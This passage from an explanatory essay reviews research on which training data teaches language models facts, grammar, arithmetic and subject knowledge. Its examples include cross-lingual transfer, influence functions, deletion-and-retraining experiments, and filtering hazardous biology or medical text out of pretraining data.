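and divided β(B) by β(A). (A straight line only approximates the curve, but it gives a simple ratio.) For English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% of one in the same language for a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% for one with 7 billion. The researchers then trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that they used separate sets of tokens, and found no transfer at all.

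So whether a document helps teach a fact depends on both what the text means and how the model represents it. In models like these, an Arabic page about the capital of France would contribute almost nothing to an answer in English. A French page might contribute more, because French and English spell "Paris" and "France" the same way.

The variety of the documents matters too. In CATT's sorting task, the model saw each rule about 200 times in training, regardless of the number of documents. Its accuracy was 55% when a single document was repeated 200 times, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 96% when 50 differently worded documents were repeated four times each. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) also notes that models have trouble retrieving a fact unless it appeared in several formats and positions in their training data. Ten reworded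 pages may therefore teach a model more than ten exact copies, though the copies would be better at helping it reproduce the text word for word.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) added new facts to the training data of a partly trained model, OLMo-7B, and measured the probability the model gave each fact after every training step. The probability jumped whenever the model trained on the fact, then fell until the next exposure. The jump was largest when the test repeated the training text, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest when the model had to combine several facts. Each document had a visible effect at the time, but the model gained lasting knowledge only when the increases from many exposures accumulated faster than they faded.

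The curve may not always be smooth. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes once a fact appears often enough, and the threshold frequency follows a power law in model size. An average over thousands of facts could look smooth even if the model learned each one suddenly. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that there may be no clear moment at which a model has learned a fact, and instead measures recall as a function of how often the fact has appeared in training.

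### Whether the whole set can be the source

A common fact has no particular source if a source has to be a document without which the model would not know the fact. That is the answer that matters to a publisher who wants to be paid because one of its pages says that Paris is the capital of France.

The reply is that the source is the whole set of documents, and that its effect can be measured. This seems right as a claim about causes. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents, their model lost much of its knowledge of common facts, which would be hard to explain if it had learned nothing from them.

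It is hard to say which documents belong to the set. Including every document that states the fact can bring in pages in other languages that may have contributed almost nothing, and leave out pages from which the model learned the names involved or the usual kind of answer. A broader rule removes more of the causes, but also text that the model needs for other things. For example, deleting every page that mentions France would keep the model from learning the country's capital, but also from learning much else about France.

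Testing the model on similar facts helps tell these cases apart. When Yu and colleagues deleted the examples that the improved EK-FAC ranked highest, accuracy fell by 46 points on the 50 facts they were tracing and by about 14 points on other facts of the same type. The difference, about 32 points, is a rough measure of the effect specific to those 50 facts. Researchers could make the same comparison for Paris by checking whether a model trained without a given set of pages can still name the capitals of Italy and Spain.

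Many people who ask for a source want to check a chatbot's claim. They can do that with a reliable page that supports the claim, without knowing which training text caused the model to learn it. A search engine can find such a page whether or not the model trained on it.

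## Do abstract concepts and skills have identifiable training causes?

To delete a fact from training data, researchers can at least start with the texts that state it. They can't trace a skill like addition this way, because a model that can add will work out 4,718 + 2,095 even if that sum appears nowhere in its training data. A concept like fairness is also hard to search for. A model could learn it from a philosophy lecture or from a story about two children fighting over a swing, even if the story never uses the word "fairness".

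### Where to draw the line around addition

Suppose researchers want to know what taught a model to add, and plan to delete some text and retrain. They could draw the line in very different places:

| What they delete | What could still teach addition | What else the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| The line "17 + 25 = 42" | Every other sum | Practically nothing |
| Every line of the form "a + b = c" | Word problems, receipts, subtraction, computer code | Very little |
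| Every text that involves arithmetic | Counting, calendars, sports scores | Multiplication, accounting, much of science |
| Every text that mentions a number | Almost nothing | Dates, prices, addresses, most news |

The first deletion would almost certainly change nothing, which would suggest that the sum had no effect. The last would almost certainly produce a model that can't add, but the model would lack so many other abilities that its failure would be weak evidence about which texts had taught addition. For the two deletions in between, the result depends on what the model can infer from the remaining texts. For example, "42 − 25 = 17" contains the same information as the deleted sum. The result also depends on the test, since a model that has never trained on a plus sign might fail at "17 + 25 =" but still correctly answer how many apples seventeen apples and twenty-five apples make.

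Texts about fairness are even harder to identify. Deleting every text that contains "fair" would remove texts about county fairs and fair weather, and would miss the story about the swing. Researchers would need people or a classifier to judge each text, and two careful people could disagree about whether that story is about fairness.

Even a single English phrase raises this problem. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested the construction in "he can't walk, let alone run" with five versions of the training data. One excluded the whole family of similar phrases, including "much less" and "never mind". Another excluded every sentence with the word "let" or "alone", about 180,000 sentences. A filter can miss relevant sentences or delete unrelated ones, and researchers have to choose which mistake to risk. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), the researchers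 wanted to remove every direct example of certain grammatical rules, and accepted that their filter would also delete some unrelated sentences.

### Rebuilding a pattern from its relatives

Grammar is a good place to test whether models still learn a pattern after researchers delete examples of it, because a computer can find most examples of a grammatical pattern. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", where "a" oddly comes before a plural. They found 2,448 of these in a 100-million-word training set, deleted them, and trained models from scratch on the remaining text, repeating some of it to keep the amount of training the same.

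To pass a test item, a model had to assign a correct phrase a higher probability than each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Random guessing would pass 6.25% of items. Models trained on all the data passed about 70%, and models trained without examples of the construction still passed 47%. Deleting the examples therefore removed only a little over a third of the models' accuracy above chance.

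The search could have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested whether that mattered by replacing 300 of the phrases with scrambled ones. This barely changed how the models judged either the scrambled or the correct order, so a few missed examples probably can't explain the result.

The models seem to have relied on related phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also deleted sentences that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "6 months is a long time", unseen phrases like "a beautiful five days" became less probable. A much larger random deletion had less effect. Deleting phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine", which look more like "a beautiful five days", had almost no effect. Someone listing the texts that teach this construction could therefore easily have included the wrong related phrases.

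### What influence studies added

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which relatives mattered. Influence functions offer a way to search for them without guessing, by ranking all the training texts. Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied them to large language models in 2023. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grosse and colleagues read the top-ranked texts and concluded that influence mostly followed surface features, not meaning. For larger models, though, the influential texts shared fewer words with the question.

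The title of a 2024 paper by Laura Ruis and colleagues, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, states its main conclusion about reasoning. Procedural text shows how to do something, such as solve an equation step by step. If a model can learn a procedure from any of many worked solutions, the influence behind that skill is probably spread over many documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrast in studies that trace model outputs to training data, between knowledge that looks memorized and reasoning that looks like generalization.

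A ranking can't show what would have happened without the top-ranked texts, however. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by retraining. They trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, then did the following for each of 15 grammatical patterns:

1. They ranked every training sentence by its estimated influence on the model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences.
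2. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern itself.
3. They deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data.
4. They retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order.
5. They repeated the retraining after deleting 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words.

Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the random deletion did, for every pattern and every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also fairly specific to each pattern. Deleting the sentences chosen for one pattern typically lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on that pattern and by 0.3 points on another.

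One test required models to choose between "themselves" and "itself" in sentences where another noun came between the subject and the pronoun. An influential training sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no noun in that position but still links "themselves" to a plural subject.

For five patterns that were common enough, Dai and colleagues deleted 60,000 direct examples instead, which did less harm than deleting the indirect ones. The comparison is biased toward the indirect examples, because they were the most influential available, while the direct examples were selected at random and many others remained. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand whether their filters had let some direct examples through. Still, the size of the effect makes it likely that much of the text that teaches a model a grammatical pattern doesn't contain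 that pattern.

Direct examples can matter more than this suggests. Sindlinger and colleagues took training datasets of up to 5.6 billion tokens and deleted all the sentences they could find with one of four grammatical patterns. In the larger datasets, accuracy on the deleted pattern fell to around chance or below for three of the four. One of the three involved words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. The model trained on the most data got 86% of those test items right before the deletion and 54% after it, where guessing would give 50%.

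These results don't necessarily conflict with Misra and Mahowald's. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose patterns that depend on a few particular words or on rare types of sentence, so the remaining text may have given the models little else to learn them from. They also trained each model with only one seed. But in the same study, deleting the sentences that linked the two names in a fact lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points, from about 20%. Some grammatical patterns may therefore have more clearly defined training causes than facts do, even though the patterns are more abstract.

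### Deleting one kind of arithmetic

Grammar tests measure a preference between two sentences. Arithmetic is closer to what people usually mean by a skill, because the model has to produce an answer. The arithmetic that Lee and colleagues mixed with web text came in four kinds, which they called families:

- *Worked examples* showed every step of a calculation, in the format of the test.
- *Primitive facts* were separate operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
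- *Verbal procedures* described the steps in words.
- *Code traces* wrote them as lines of a program.

The test had 200 problems in which the model had to add and then multiply. The training data never combined the two operations in that order, so the model couldn't solve the problems just by repeating a calculation it had seen.

Lee and colleagues deleted one family at a time and retrained part of the run, using three seeds for each deletion. They did this for a model with 86 million parameters and one with 152 million. The table gives the average number of problems solved, with the difference from a random deletion in brackets:

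| What they deleted | 86 million parameters | 152 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 (−45.3) | 0 (−148.0) |
| Primitive facts | 36 (−9.3) | 126 (−22.0) |
| Verbal procedures | 47 (+1.7) | 143.7 (−4.3) |
| Code traces | 43 (−2.7) | 139 (−9.0) |
| Web text | 52 (+7.0) | 163 (+15.0) |
| Random blocks | 45 | 148 |

For the smaller model, the drop in performance from deleting worked examples was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the drop from deleting primitive facts was not (p = 0.23). Deleting verbal procedures or web text did not reduce performance. For the larger model, the drop from deleting primitive facts was significant too (p = 0.015).

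The random deletion is necessary because losing any training data can make a model worse. The smaller model solved 64 problems in the base run, 47 after verbal procedures were deleted, 52 after web text was deleted, and 45 after the random deletion. The random deletion lowered the score most, so the kind of text does not explain the other two losses. Lee and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps.

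Comparisons can be unfair even when the same amount of text is deleted each time. In the larger model's data, that amount was all of an arithmetic family but only a quarter of the web text. Deleting web text therefore raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57.1%, which could explain why the model improved. Because three quarters of the web text remained, the result doesn't show that the model could have done without any.

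The result for worked examples is also ambiguous. They were the only family written in the test's format, so models trained without them may have been able to do the arithmetic without knowing how to set out the answer. Format had a large effect in Lee and colleagues' other tests, where models solved up to 99% of a set of problems in a familiar notation but at most 2% of the same problems in plain English. Primitive facts didn't share the test's format or show how to chain two operations. Deleting them caused far fewer failures, but those failures are clearer evidence that the deleted text had taught some of the arithmetic itself.

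The models also learned something narrower than addition. They were trained to add numbers up to 99, and none got more than 0.5% of sums right when the operands had three digits. An experiment on these models can identify what taught them to add small numbers in a particular notation, but the result may not apply to a model that can add numbers of any length.

Text can contribute to a skill before the model starts learning it. Lee and colleagues pretrained one model on web text and another on computer code, both without arithmetic, then gave them the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Yet deleting the code traces from the arithmetic stage did no more harm than a random deletion. The earlier code may have prepared the model to learn arithmetic faster, and deleting text only from later training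 would not reveal this effect.

### Deleting a whole subject

Some developers want to delete a subject from the training data for practical reasons, such as keeping a model from helping to make biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to hazardous biology.

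They used another language model to extract technical terms from about 24,500 documents on the subject, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stricter of their two filters deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage, and deleted only 4.96% of them. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, which meant repeating a little of the remaining data.

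O'Brien and colleagues measured the lost knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model could score well without knowing the biology. To prevent this, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For another version with 1,076 questions, they left the options out of the prompt and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer.

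The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension weren't noticeably worse. The knowledge seems to have been absent, not just hidden. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail after a few hundred steps of further training on the subject, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps.

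The filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Deleting the documents had removed facts, but not the skill of reading about them. Whether the deleted documents had taught the model "biology" therefore depends on whether the word means those facts or that skill.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show that the result depends on how the concept's boundary is drawn. They tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. To get examples of medical text, they used features inside another language model. Each feature had a description of what it responds to, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted these descriptions into medical and non-medical. They then trained a smaller classifier on the examples and used it to filter the rest of the data.

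The classifier deleted between 3% and 50% of the training tokens, depending on how confident it had to be that a token was medical. Deleting more tokens made the models worse at predicting medical papers, but also worse at predicting biology papers. Medical text had no natural boundary, so how much of the model's medical ability came from it depends on the confidence setting.

Rathi and Radford also found that deleting individual medical tokens from the training data weakened a model's ability to predict medical text more than deleting whole medical documents. With the tokens removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With the documents removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. A document filter can miss a few medical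 sentences in an article about something else, and a model can learn from those sentences. They mention that GPT-2 learned some basic French from bits of French in English pages.

On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. One model answered a question by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. But the classifier identified text about medicine, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine. The filter probably missed some influential text and deleted some that had no effect.

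Filtering has worked less well for tendencies such as producing toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the data, whereas a model can be toxic without any specific knowledge. Documents may also be the wrong unit to filter. Matlin and colleagues describe a study in which deleting the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead penalized small clusters of influential tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little damage to fluency.

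### Whether the question has an answer

It may make no sense to ask what caused a model to learn fairness. The counterfactual test requires a dataset that matches the training data except that fairness is missing, and no such dataset exists. Many datasets could each leave out different things, and nothing about fairness makes one of them the right comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their method. If a model acquires a property by combining what it learned from different examples, no set of examples fully isolates that property. It is then not well defined which group of examples the test should remove.

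Researchers can instead specify the intervention: which rule selects the text, whether they delete documents or tokens, what replaces the deleted text, and how they will test the model. The question then has a definite answer, which depends on all four choices, and they can find it by retraining. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, giving it less weight and replacing a whole mixture of data are different changes, so estimating the effect of one doesn't tell us the effect of another.

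The second view seems right about the experiments. Lee and colleagues' models solved none of the test problems after the worked examples were removed, and nobody has to define arithmetic to establish that. But the skeptic can reply that deleting whatever a classifier flags as medical shows only the effect of the flagged text. To conclude that medical writing taught the model medicine, one also has to argue that the classifier drew a reasonable boundary around medical writing.

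That argument is easier to make if drawing the line in different places gives similar results. Rathi and Radford's token and document filters removed quite different amounts of text, but both left the models near chance on medical exams. It also helps to show that the damage is specific, as Dai and colleagues did by testing each deletion on the other grammatical patterns. Both would be harder to show for fairness, because reasonable people would draw very different lines, and a deletion wide enough to remove the concept would probably also remove much of what the model knows about promises, punishment and games.

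Even a fully specified experiment usually identifies a kind of text rather than particular documents. Lee and colleagues' rankings of individual blocks didn't carry over to other runs, but worked examples and primitive facts kept appearing among the most influential blocks. These experiments could show whether a certain kind of arithmetic worksheet made a difference, but not whether any one worksheet did.
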